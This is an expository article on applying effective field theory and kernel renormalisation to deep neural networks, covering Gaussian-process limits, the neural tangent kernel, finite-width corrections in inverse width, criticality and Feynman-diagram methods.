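# Effective field theory and the renormalisation of kernels in deep networks

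## Wide networks as random functions: kernels, limits and the language of field theory

Effective field theory and kernel renormalisation are methods from theoretical physics for predicting what a trained neural network computes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. A network can have millions of weights, too many to reason about one at a time. Physicists have the same problem with the molecules of a gas, and they handle it by averaging over every arrangement of molecules consistent with the few things they can measure. For networks, the equivalent is to average over all settings of the weights that fit the training data, and to calculate the average prediction and how much the predictions vary between networks.

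The calculation starts from a solvable case, a network with infinitely wide layers. Choosing its weights at random turns the network into a random function called a Gaussian process, which is completely determined by a table of similarities between inputs, the kernel. Radford Neal showed this in the mid-1990s for networks with a single hidden layer (his book on the subject appeared in 1996), and Christopher Williams worked out some of the kernels in closed form in 1997. The result was then little extended for about twenty years, perhaps because the field was busy with other techniques, as Halverson (2025) guesses in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced a second kernel, which governs how a very wide network changes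 while it trains. Real networks have finite width, and researchers on kernel renormalisation try to keep the kernel and work out how finite width and the training data alter it.

### Why a wide random network is Gaussian

Take a fully connected network, the plainest kind, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. It has $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units each, and $N$ is its width. Unit $i$ of the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, its pre-activation:

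$$h^{(1)}_i(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}W^{(1)}_{ik}\,x_k .$$

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of the layer below, and a last set of weights $a_j$, the readout, produces a single output:

$$h^{(\ell+1)}_i(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij}\,\varphi\big(h^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big),\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\varphi\big(h^{(L)}_j(x)\big).$$

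Many papers add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but nothing below depends on it. Before training, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$.

Now suppose that there is one hidden layer, and fix an input $x$. The output $f(x)$ is a sum of $N$ terms $a_j\varphi(h_j(x))$, divided by $\sqrt N$. Each term involves only its own unit's weights, so the terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero because $a_j$ has mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of $f(x)$ over draws of the weights approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows, even if the individual terms are not Gaussian. The argument also works for several inputs at once, since the list $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_P)$ is a sum of $N$ independent lists, again divided by $\sqrt N$. A random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian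 process. Since the mean is zero, the limiting process is determined by its covariance $K(x,x')$, the average of $f(x)f(x')$ over draws of the weights, which is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

For deeper networks the argument climbs one layer at a time. Lee and colleagues also give a second derivation, which matters more for finite width. Define the empirical kernel of a hidden layer as the overlap between the activations that the layer gives to two inputs:

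$$K_E^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\varphi\big(h^{(\ell)}_j(x)\big)\,\varphi\big(h^{(\ell)}_j(x')\big).$$

For a fixed empirical kernel in one layer, the pre-activations of the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because they are sums of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients. Finite width therefore matters only because the empirical kernel varies between random networks, with a variance that shrinks like $1/N$. At infinite width, every random network has the same kernel.

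### The recursion, with one step by hand

The non-fluctuating values follow a recursion. It begins with the covariance of the first layer's pre-activations, $K^{(1)}(x,x')=s^2\,x\cdot x'/d$, and each further layer applies

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=s^2\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi(u)\,\varphi(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two Gaussian numbers with variances $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(\ell)}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{(\ell)}(x,x')$. After one application for each of the $L$ hidden layers, the result is the NNGP kernel. Only three numbers go into each step for a pair of inputs, and no training takes place anywhere: the architecture, the activation function and $s^2$ settle the kernel in advance.

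It helps to do a step by hand. Take two orthogonal inputs of unit length, ReLU units and $s^2=2$. Write $q$ for the variance of each first-layer pre-activation. Orthogonal inputs give uncorrelated $u$ and $v$, so the average of $\varphi(u)\varphi(v)$ is the square of the average of $\varphi(u)$. For a Gaussian of variance $q$ the average of the positive part is $\sqrt{q/2\pi}$, and so the new covariance is $2\cdot q/2\pi=q/\pi$. The new variance is $2\cdot q/2=q$, since ReLU throws away half of the square. The correlation, covariance divided by variance, has gone from 0 to $1/\pi\approx0.318$. In general a correlation $\rho$ becomes

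$$\rho'=\frac1\pi\Big[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho\Big],$$

and putting in 0.318 gives $(0.948+0.603)/\pi\approx0.494$. Another layer would bring it to about 0.605.

As a random ReLU network gets deeper, it represents even unrelated inputs more and more similarly, and their correlation slowly approaches 1. Lee and colleagues found that, with depth, the information about the data is contained in ever smaller differences between kernel entries. Once these differences fall below numerical precision, prediction accuracy drops to chance. The differences shrink most slowly at special settings of the weight and bias variances, and the Gaussian processes that Lee and colleagues tested classified images best near those settings.

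### Training as a population of networks

Data enter through Bayes' rule. There are $P$ training examples, each an input $x_\mu$ with a label $y_\mu$. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $p(\theta)$ for their Gaussian distribution before training (the prior), and measure misfit by the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_\mu (y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu))^2$. Each network then receives a probability in proportion to its prior and its fit:

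$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})=\frac1Z\,p(\theta)\,e^{-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_\mu (y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu))^2},\qquad Z=\int d\theta\;p(\theta)\,e^{-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_\mu (y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu))^2}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. Near $T=0$, only networks that reproduce the labels almost exactly have significant probability, while at higher $T$ networks that fit less well also contribute. In statistical terms, $T$ corresponds to the variance of the noise on the labels. The normaliser $Z$ is the partition function, and differentiating its logarithm with respect to suitable auxiliary terms gives averages such as the mean prediction or the test error.

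Langevin dynamics is a training procedure that, in the long run, visits each setting of the weights with the probability above. It runs gradient descent (small repeated steps that lower the loss) while pulling every weight towards zero and adding random noise of strength $T$ at every step. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, concede that it could in principle take very long to settle, but cite experiments in which the networks' outputs and pre-activations settled in reasonable time. This does not establish whether ordinary training leads to a similar population of networks.

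The loss depends on the weights only through the $P$ outputs. One can therefore first collect all the weights that give a particular list of outputs $f_1,\dots,f_P$, and call their total prior probability $P_0(f_1,\dots,f_P)$:

$$Z=\int df_1\cdots df_P\;P_0(f_1,\dots,f_P)\;e^{-\frac1{2T}\sum_\mu (y_\mu-f_\mu)^2}.$$

No approximation has happened yet. All the difficulty of the network now sits in $P_0$, and at infinite width $P_0$ is Gaussian with covariance $K$, the $P\times P$ matrix of NNGP kernel values between training inputs. The remaining integral is elementary. For a new input $x_*$, with $k_*$ the list of its $P$ kernel values with the training inputs, the mean and variance of the prediction are

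$$\bar f(x_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+T\,I)^{-1}y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}f(x_*)=K(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+T\,I)^{-1}k_* .$$

These are the formulas of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method with a long history outside neural networks. The mean is a linear combination of the training labels, with coefficients that depend on the similarity between inputs. The variance falls below its prior value when the new input resembles the training inputs, and it does not depend on the labels.

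Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of labels over the training set that multiplication by $K$ rescales by a factor $\lambda_k$, its eigenvalue. The mean prediction on the training inputs recovers a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+T)$ of the part of the labels along that pattern. It therefore recovers this part almost fully when $\lambda_k$ is far above $T$, and hardly at all when $\lambda_k$ is far below $T$.

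The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of Jacot and colleagues answers a different question, namely how the output moves under gradient descent without noise. It compares two inputs by how similarly their outputs respond to small changes of the weights:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

By the chain rule, the rate of change of $f(x)$ during training is minus the sum over training examples of $\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu)$, up to a factor of the learning rate. This holds for any network, but $\Theta$ usually depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width $\Theta$ is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. Weights of order 1 then need to move only by about $1/\sqrt N$ each, because $N$ small coordinated moves add up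 to a change of order 1 in the output. With $\Theta$ constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors decays exponentially, fastest for the largest eigenvalues. Averaged over random initial weights, the output of the fully trained network equals the prediction of Gaussian process regression at $T=0$ with $\Theta$ in place of $K$.

### What physicists mean by a field theory

A field is a quantity that has a value at every point of a space, like the height of a stretched membrane. A statistical field theory gives a probability to every possible shape of the field, and physicists write that probability as $e^{-S}$, where the number $S$ is the action of the shape. The output $f(x)$ of a network has a value at every input $x$, so a population of random networks is a field theory over the space of inputs. At infinite width its action, on the training data, is

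$$S[f]=\tfrac12\sum_{\mu\nu}f_\mu\,[K^{-1}]_{\mu\nu}\,f_\nu+\frac1{2T}\sum_\mu (f_\mu-y_\mu)^2 .$$

Ringel and colleagues interpret the second term as an energy and the first as an entropy, which reflects how many weight settings produce a given function. The entropy term is small for functions that a large volume of weights produces, and large for functions that random weights almost never produce. They use this to explain an old puzzle about why networks with far more weights than examples, which can fit the data perfectly in countless ways, don't end up with an absurd fit. Functions that fit the examples but behave erratically between them occupy so little of the space of weights that training is unlikely to find them.

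An action with only quadratic terms in $f$ defines a free theory, so called because in particle physics such actions describe particles that pass through one another without interacting. Free theories are Gaussian, and the average of any product of outputs reduces to products of kernel entries. An action with further terms, such as fourth-order ones, defines an interacting theory, which one usually has to approximate. The simplest sign of interaction is a nonzero connected four-point function. This is the average of the product of four outputs minus the contributions from the three ways of pairing them, and it vanishes for a Gaussian. Halverson shows that for a network with one hidden layer it is exactly proportional to $1/N$. Width therefore acts as an inverse interaction strength, and one way to go beyond the infinite network is to add a series of corrections in $1/N$.

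An effective theory describes a system using a few large-scale variables, with all finer detail averaged over. An engineer calculating the flow of water, for example, uses pressure and viscosity and ignores molecules, although the molecules determine the viscosity. To derive an effective theory, we integrate out the unwanted variables by summing or integrating over them. This leaves an effective action for the remaining variables, the order parameters. If a large number such as $N$ multiplies this action, one value of the order parameters is overwhelmingly more probable than the rest, and we find it by solving an equation in which each order parameter depends on its own value. Physicists call this the saddle-point approximation.

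| In the network | In field theory |
|---|---|
| Weights | Microscopic variables |
| Output as a function of the input | Field |
| Loss | Energy |
| Noise in training, or tolerated misfit | Temperature |
| Kernel | Two-point function, the average of a product of two field values |
| Infinite width, standard scaling | Free theory |
| Non-Gaussian effects of finite width | Interactions |
| Integral over all weights | Partition function |
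| Summary variables left after that integral | Order parameters |

Some entries in this dictionary are less solid than others. Huang and Deng (2026) give a longer version in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* and warn that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and usually changes with the training protocol. They add that the noise in everyday training varies with the weights and the data, so an equilibrium at a single temperature need not exist. Langevin training avoids this second problem because its noise is uniform by design.

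Theorists hope to predict from a few quantities how well a network of given width and depth will perform on unseen data, and to describe what its hidden layers have learned. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty: solvable theories tend to be linear. If a linear equation described a trained transformer (the architecture of large language models), the transformer would be a linear model, which nobody believes because linear models perform so much worse. They therefore propose predicting typical behaviour rather than individual cases. Spin-glass theory, the physics of disordered magnets, does this for 3-SAT, a hard logic problem. Although no formula solves a particular instance, the ratio of constraints to variables is enough to predict whether a large random instance will be easy. Ringel and colleagues also warn that solving the equations of some proposed theories of deep learning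 takes more computation than training the network.

### What a fixed kernel misses

The NNGP kernel does not depend on the labels. An infinitely wide network therefore compares photographs in the same way whether the task is to sort cats from dogs or indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Training only changes how it combines the labels. The same is true of the NTK, and Halverson objects that interpolation by a fixed rule hardly counts as learning. Real networks change their hidden representations in response to the data, which is called feature learning. Ringel and colleagues think the best evidence for this is that engineers can keep the early layers of a network trained on one task, put new layers on top, and train only those for a related task, so the early layers must have learned something useful.

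Learning with a fixed kernel can take a very large number of examples. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so it does not change when all the inputs are rotated together. There are roughly $d^q$ independent polynomials of degree $q$ in $d$ variables. By this symmetry they all have the same eigenvalue, and since the kernel's eigenvalues have a bounded sum, that eigenvalue is of order $d^{-q}$ at most. Learning one of these polynomials therefore takes about $d^q$ examples. Ringel and colleagues consider a product of three nearby pixel values, which is an ordinary local feature. To learn it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a fully connected network would need a number of examples equal to the cube of the number of input variables, which is impractically large. A network that could discover which three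 pixels matter would not need so many.

Experiments on real images give more mixed results. Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with trained fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ReLU units, the best Gaussian process classified 55.7% of test images correctly and the best network 53.1%. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, the scores were 98.8% and 98.6%. The trained networks also came closer to the Gaussian process as they got wider. This is good evidence that the infinite-width limit describes something real, but the comparison favours the limit, because fully connected networks are widely thought to do little feature learning on these images, as *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) notes. Convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, are a better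 test, and there the Gaussian process falls behind the finite network by around 5%, according to Ringel and colleagues. They also find the limit hard to justify at realistic sizes, because the error from ignoring finite width shrinks with $N$ but grows with the amount of data, so a network a thousand units wide is not effectively infinite if it trains on fifty thousand images.

### Width, data and the size of the output

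The term "large network" is therefore too vague unless one also says what else grows. In the simplest limit, $N$ goes to infinity while $P$ stays fixed. The NNGP kernel and the NTK arise in this limit, which many authors call lazy because the features do not change.

In the proportional regime, $N$ and $P$ grow together with $\alpha=P/N$ fixed. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this is closer to practice, since realistic networks are large but not large compared with their data sets. Suppose all of a hidden layer's overlaps are rescaled by the same fixed factor. Under the prior, the probability of this rescaling falls exponentially with $N$. The data favour or oppose it with a strength that grows with $P$, since each example adds its own term to the loss. When $P$ is fixed, the prior dominates as $N$ grows, and the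 kernel keeps its infinite-width value. When $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, the two effects are of the same order and the kernel changes. Baglioni and colleagues mention that limits in which $P$ grows faster than $N$ may also matter, because the number of weights in a deep network grows like $N^2$, but nobody has explored these limits and they expect them to be extremely difficult for real data.

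The scale of the output is a separate choice. Standard scaling divides the readout by $\sqrt N$, as in the formulas above, while mean-field scaling (also called μP) divides it by $N$. Under mean-field scaling, a random network's output is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and therefore close to zero, so its hidden units have to align with the task to reach labels of order 1. Features consequently change by a finite amount even at infinite width. In the Bayesian set-up with $P$ fixed, one also has to lower the temperature in proportion to $1/N$, or the prior would hold the output near zero. Huang and Deng illustrate the contrast in a network that learns from a target with two hidden directions. Under mean-field scaling the weights move far from their starting points and gather along those directions, while under NTK scaling they stay close to where they began.

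### The kernel inside the network and the kernel in the formula

Once the kernel can change, "kernel" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The empirical kernel is the matrix of overlaps between a hidden layer's activations on the training inputs, measured in a particular network. The renormalised kernel is the matrix that, substituted for $K$ in the regression formulas, reproduces the predictions of a population of trained finite-width networks, and one cannot read it off from the activations. Baglioni and colleagues call the two conceptually distinct and note that they coincide only in the NNGP limit.

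If a network's hidden weights are fixed and only its readout weights are averaged over, the mean prediction is exactly Gaussian process regression with that network's empirical kernel. Averaging over the whole population also includes many settings of the hidden weights, each with its own empirical kernel. Because the regression formula contains a matrix inverse, the average of these predictions generally differs from the prediction made with the average kernel. Kernel renormalisation replaces $K$ with the single matrix that gives the correct mean prediction for the whole population.

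*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of that change. Kernel rescaling multiplies the whole matrix by a common factor, while kernel adaptation changes it in particular directions that depend on the data. This distinction is largely independent of the choice between standard and mean-field scaling.

Replacing the kernel $K$ by $QK$, with $Q$ a single number, changes the mean prediction only by turning $T$ into $T/Q$. The variance undergoes the same change of temperature and is also multiplied by $Q$. Near $T=0$, the mean prediction therefore hardly moves and the variance is proportional to $Q$. At such low temperatures, rescaling can improve on the infinite-width limit only by making the members of the population agree more closely. If their mean prediction also improves, the kernel must have changed by more than an overall factor.

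## Small corrections in inverse width: random networks before training

At infinite width every random network has the same kernel. At a width of $N = 100$, two random networks have slightly different empirical kernels, and the deviation in one layer carries over into the next. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) calculates how these deviations build up. It starts from the infinitely wide network and adds corrections in powers of $1/N$, usually keeping only the first. Much of the book covers networks whose weights are still random, and later chapters use the results as the starting point for training.

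### A linear network, solved exactly

The corrections are easiest to follow in a deep network with no activation function, $\varphi(z)=z$. Such a network computes only linear functions of its input, but its output is still not Gaussian over draws of the weights, because it contains a product of $L+1$ random matrices.

Fix one input, and let $q^{(\ell)}$ be the average of the squared pre-activations over the $N$ units of layer $\ell$. Given layer $\ell$, the pre-activations of the next layer are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $s^2q^{(\ell)}$, so

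$$q^{(\ell+1)}=s^2\,q^{(\ell)}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_j^2 ,$$

where the $g_j$ are independent Gaussians of variance 1. The last factor equals 1 on average, so the average of $q$ gets multiplied by $s^2$ at every layer. With $s^2=1.1$ it grows about 117-fold over fifty layers, and with $s^2=0.9$ it falls to half a per cent of its initial value. Only $s^2=1$ keeps it steady. Physicists call such a setting critical, by analogy with the temperature that separates the magnetic phase of iron from the non-magnetic one.

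The spread around the average needs a second calculation. Since $g^2$ has variance 2, the square of the random factor averages $1+2/N$. Given the last hidden layer, the output $f$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2q^{(L)}$, and the fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance. One factor of $1+2/N$ comes from each hidden layer, and therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E[f^4]}{3\,(\mathbb E[f^2])^2}=\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^{L}=1+\frac{2L}{N}+\cdots$$

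For a Gaussian output this ratio would be 1. At $N=100$ it compares with its own expansion as follows.

| Hidden layers $L$ | Exact | First order in $1/N$ | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.104 | 1.10 | 1.104 |
| 20 | 1.486 | 1.40 | 1.476 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 3.00 | 4.98 |

In a network of width $N=100$, the first-order formula is accurate at five layers, but it falls short by a quarter at fifty layers and by more than half at a hundred. The small parameter of the expansion is therefore $L/N$ rather than $1/N$. For large $N$, the ratio of the fourth moment to its Gaussian value is close to $e^{2L/N}$. The first-order formula fails sooner for higher moments. The corresponding ratio for the sixth moment is close to $e^{6L/N}$, and is about 19 at $N=100$ and $L=50$. If the widths differ, each layer contributes its own factor $1+2/N_\ell$ to the fourth-moment ratio,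 so a single layer of ten units raises it about as much as ten layers of a hundred units.

These moments are large because $q^{(L)}$ is a product of many random factors, so most networks fall below the average and a few lie far above it. For $N=100$ and $L=50$, the median of $q$ is about 0.6 times its mean, and roughly two thirds of networks lie between 0.2 and 1.7 times the mean. At $L=500$, the median is below one per cent of the mean. Even at the critical setting, a typical network of that shape therefore shrinks its signal almost to nothing, while a few amplify it enough to keep the average at 1. Roberts and colleagues call such networks overly deep and regard them as useless in practice.

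The result also depends on the order of the limits. If the width goes to infinity first, the output is Gaussian at any depth, but if the depth does, every moment above the second diverges at any width. If both grow with $L/N$ fixed, the result is the exponentials above.

### The same calculation with an activation function

With a nonlinear $\varphi$ there is usually no exact answer, but two recursions give the leading terms. The first is the kernel recursion of infinitely wide networks. For one input, and now with a random bias of variance $s_b^2$ in every unit, it reads

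$$K^{(\ell+1)}=s_b^2+s^2\,\langle\varphi^2\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}},$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle_K$ is the average over a Gaussian $z$ of variance $K$. The second recursion follows the spread between networks. Let $V^{(\ell+1)}$ be $N$ times the variance of the empirical kernel $K_E^{(\ell)}(x,x)$, which makes $V$ of order 1. The connected four-point function of the output at a single input is then $3V^{(L+1)}/N$. To leading order, for layers of equal width,

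$$V^{(\ell+1)}=s^4\big[\langle\varphi^4\rangle-\langle\varphi^2\rangle^2\big]+\chi_\parallel^2\,V^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\parallel=s^2\,\frac{d}{dK}\langle\varphi^2\rangle_K .$$

The first term is new sampling noise. The empirical kernel averages over only $N$ units, so it differs randomly from its expected value. The second term is variance inherited from the previous layer. If a network's kernel at layer $\ell$ is too large by a small amount $\delta$, it will be too large by $\chi_\parallel\delta$ one layer later, so the inherited variance is multiplied by $\chi_\parallel^2$. In the first layer $V$ is zero, because sums of Gaussian weights with fixed inputs are exactly Gaussian.

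With several inputs, $V$ has an entry for every two pairs of inputs, equal to $N$ times the covariance of the two kernel entries. Writing $\varphi_1$ for $\varphi(z(x_1))$ and so on, the recursion becomes

$$V^{(\ell+1)}_{12,34}=s^4\big[\langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle-\langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\rangle\langle\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle\big]+\sum_{a,b,c,d}J_{12,ab}\,V^{(\ell)}_{ab,cd}\,J_{34,cd},\qquad J_{12,ab}=\frac{s^2}2\Big\langle\frac{\partial^2(\varphi_1\varphi_2)}{\partial z_a\,\partial z_b}\Big\rangle .$$

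Here $J$ is the response of one kernel entry to a small change in a kernel entry of the layer below. Each Gaussian integral in the formula involves at most four inputs, regardless of the size of the data set.

A nonzero $V$ also means the units of a layer are dependent. They all share one empirical kernel, so if one unit has an unusually large pre-activation, the others probably do too. The average kernel itself shifts by an amount of order $1/N$, for which Roberts and colleagues derive a separate recursion. They treat that shift as a minor numerical effect and the coupling between units as the truly new effect of finite width, because it is absent in an infinitely wide network.

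Their derivation is rigorous by the standards of physics, and in 2022 Boris Hanin gave a mathematical proof of the underlying structure for activation functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. The connected function of $2k$ outputs is of order $1/N^{k-1}$, and at leading order its recursion involves only connected functions of the same or lower order in the layer below. One can therefore solve the equations in sequence and stop at any order. Hanin also found that terms of order $1/N^k$ often grow like $L^k$, so corrections in nonlinear networks often depend on $L/N$, as the linear example suggests.

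### Depth as a flow

In physics, a renormalisation group calculation splits a field into short-wavelength and long-wavelength fluctuations, averages over the short ones, and tracks how the equations for the long ones change. Repeating this gives a flow. Roberts and colleagues apply the same procedure to layers. They average over the first hidden layer to get an effective action for the second, then over the second to get one for the third. Each action has a quadratic term, set by the inverse of $K$, and a fourth-order term with strength proportional to $V/N$. The two recursions describe how the strengths of these two terms change with depth.

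Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows along the flow and irrelevant if it decays to zero. In the critical linear network, the fourth-order coupling $V$ grows by $2K^2$ at every layer while $K$ stays constant, so $V$ is relevant. If the fourth-order coupling were irrelevant, adding layers would make a network more like its infinitely wide counterpart, and deep learning would reduce to the theory of Gaussian processes.

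Roberts and colleagues also present the flow as a precise version of the popular account of deep networks, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into fur, and late layers recognise ears and tails. This comparison seems too generous for random networks. Averaging over layers does discard detail, but random weights are not tuned to edges or ears, and the recursions depend on the images only through their overlaps. Other authors remove modes of the kernel instead of layers, which is closer to how physicists renormalise a field.

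### Critical initialisation and classes of activation function

For a nonlinear network, criticality involves two conditions. Suppose the kernel recursion has a fixed point $K^*$, a value that the next layer reproduces. A small difference in length between two inputs gets multiplied at each layer by $\chi_\parallel$, evaluated at $K^*$. A small difference in direction, between inputs of equal length, has its square multiplied by a second factor,

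$$\chi_\perp=s^2\,\langle(\varphi')^2\rangle_{K^*}.$$

If either number differs from 1, the corresponding difference grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. If it shrinks, the later layers soon represent two different inputs almost identically. The prescription is to choose $s^2$ and $s_b^2$ so that both numbers equal 1. This choice also matters for training, because $\chi_\perp$ also controls how strongly the pre-activations respond to changes in the input, and gradients are subject to the same exponential growth or decay.

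For ReLU, $\langle\varphi^2\rangle_K=K/2$ and the average of $(\varphi')^2$ is $\tfrac12$, so both factors are $s^2/2$ and the network is critical at $s^2=2$ with no bias. The correlation between two unrelated inputs then still approaches 1, but as a power of the depth rather than exponentially.

Activation functions that can reach criticality do so in three ways:

- For linear units, ReLU and its relatives, the activation scales in proportion to its input on each side of zero. The kernel keeps whatever value it has in the first layer, so the network remembers the length of every input.
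- For tanh and sine, the kernel decays slowly towards zero. For tanh, $\langle\varphi^2\rangle_K\approx K-2K^2$, which makes $s^2=1$ critical and gives $K\approx1/(2\ell)$ at layer $\ell$. After fifty layers it is about 0.01 for any input of reasonable size.
- For GELU and SWISH, two smooth relatives of ReLU, the kernel approaches a nonzero value, again as a power of the depth.

Roberts and colleagues call these universality classes, borrowing the physicists' term for different materials that behave identically near a critical point. The classes matter for the size of the finite-width corrections too. Putting each critical setting into the recursion for $V$ gives the amount by which the fourth moment of the output exceeds its Gaussian value:

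| Activation | Critical setting | Relative excess, first order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $s^2=1$, no bias | $2L/N$ |
| ReLU | $s^2=2$, no bias | $5L/N$ |
| tanh | $s^2=1$, no bias | about $2L/(3N)$ |

The excess is always proportional to $L/N$, but the coefficient varies by a factor of more than seven. The argument from the linear example is still exact for ReLU, with $1+5/N$ in place of $1+2/N$. A ReLU network with $N=100$ and $L=50$ has a fourth moment about 11.5 times the Gaussian value, while the first-order estimate is 3.5 times. The expansion is still usable for a tanh network of the same shape, so how small $L/N$ must be depends on the activation function.

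*Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single condition governs all the higher correlations, although each has its own recursion and could in principle need its own tuning beyond that of the two variances. The recursion for $V$ suggests why. Its inherited term contains $\chi_\parallel$, the factor that also governs disturbances of the kernel, so when $\chi_\parallel=1$ the inherited part neither explodes nor vanishes, and $V$ grows only by the noise each layer adds.

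### Repairing an activation function

In *Why Rectified Power Unit Networks Fail and How to Improve It*, Kim and Kang (2024) used the two criticality conditions to diagnose and repair the rectified power unit, an activation function that computes $z^p$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. Powers above 1 give a smooth network, which is convenient for solving differential equations, but deep networks of these units fail to train. Kim and Kang trace this failure to the ratio $\chi_\parallel/\chi_\perp$, which is $(2p-1)/p$ for any variances and any kernel. It equals 1 only for $p=1$, which is ReLU, so no initialisation can satisfy both conditions for a higher power.

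With $p=2$, no bias and $s^2=2/3$, the kernel recursion is $K\to K^2$. A kernel that starts at 1.1 therefore reaches about $10^{42}$ after ten layers, and one that starts at 0.9 falls to about $10^{-47}$.

Kim and Kang's modified unit computes $z(1+z)^p$ for $z$ above $-1$ and zero below. It is almost the identity near zero, so $s^2=1$ is critical in the limit of a small kernel. The kernel still grows by about $c_pK^2$ per layer, where $c_p=3p(2p-1)$. After $L$ layers it is roughly $K_0/(1-\tau)$, where $K_0$ is its initial value and $\tau=c_pK_0L$. They therefore scale the inputs to keep $\tau$ small, with a default of 0.01. For $p=2$ and 32 layers, this makes a typical pre-activation about 0.004, so the network is very nearly linear when training starts.

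The modified networks trained where the original ones diverged or stalled in tests on four differential equations, on handwritten digits using networks of up to 32 layers, and on small colour photographs using six architectures with residual connections (links that add a layer's input to its output). On the photographs, they trained only in architectures that keep the kernel small. Their accuracy matched that of GELU and a similar smooth unit on two of the equations, at five and seven hidden layers, and was lower on the other tasks. On the digits, the largest workable $\tau$ fell with depth, an empirical finding that was not derived from the theory. The analysis correctly identified which networks could train, but gave little indication of how accurate they would be.

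### What the diagrams do

The algebra behind these recursions grows quickly with each order in $1/N$. Particle physicists organise similar calculations with Feynman diagrams, graphs in which every line and junction stands for a factor in a formula. To calculate a correlation, one draws every graph that the rules allow at the desired order, writes down the term each one represents, and adds the terms. Banta and colleagues worked out such rules for the pre-activations of random networks.

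Their derivation of the four-point recursion needs two diagrams. Four external lines, one for each pre-activation, join in pairs, and each pair attaches to one unit of the layer below with a factor of $1/N$. If both pairs attach to the same unit, there are $N$ choices of unit and two factors of $1/N$, which gives the fresh noise term, of order $1/N$. If they attach to different units, there are about $N^2$ choices, which cancels the two factors. But different units are independent in an infinitely wide network, so this diagram vanishes unless it includes the four-point function of the layer below, which is of order $1/N$ and gives the inherited term. Swapping the two lines that run to either unit leaves the diagram unchanged, and this symmetry gives the factor of $\tfrac14$ inside the two $J$'s.

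The diagrams also resolve a difficulty with the action. The fourth-order term has strength $1/N$, but it couples all $N^2$ pairs of units in a layer, so its total contribution looks as large as the quadratic term's. Roberts and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all but a few units of the layer. Banta and colleagues add auxiliary variables, which physicists call ghosts, with couplings of the opposite sign. The unwanted contributions then cancel, as they must, because nothing in a deeper layer can affect a shallower one. Banta and colleagues also used these rules to derive new results for the connected functions of six and eight pre-activations.

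The approach extends to other architectures. *Analysis of Fourier Neural Operators via Effective Field Theory* (2025) derives the four-point recursion for networks that process a function frequency by frequency, and similar calculations exist for transformers at initialisation.

### The tangent kernel at finite width

Correlations of pre-activations describe a network only before training. Describing training also requires the NTK, which does not stay fixed at finite width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) extended the diagrams to the NTK. This required a different derivation because the rules for pre-activations rely on each layer being Gaussian given the one below, whereas the NTK is quadratic in the weights.

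One of their results is that, for activation functions such as ReLU that scale with their input, the average of the diagonal entry $\Theta(x,x)$ has no finite-width correction at any order. The same is true of the diagonal of the NNGP kernel, because for ReLU $\langle\varphi^2\rangle_K$ is proportional to $K$, so random fluctuations of the kernel above and below its mean cancel exactly in the average. Entries for two different inputs depend nonlinearly on the kernel, so the cancellation fails for them. Individual networks still vary around the average in both cases. When Guillen and colleagues sampled random networks, they found no correction on the diagonal for ReLU and leaky ReLU, and a clear one for GELU.

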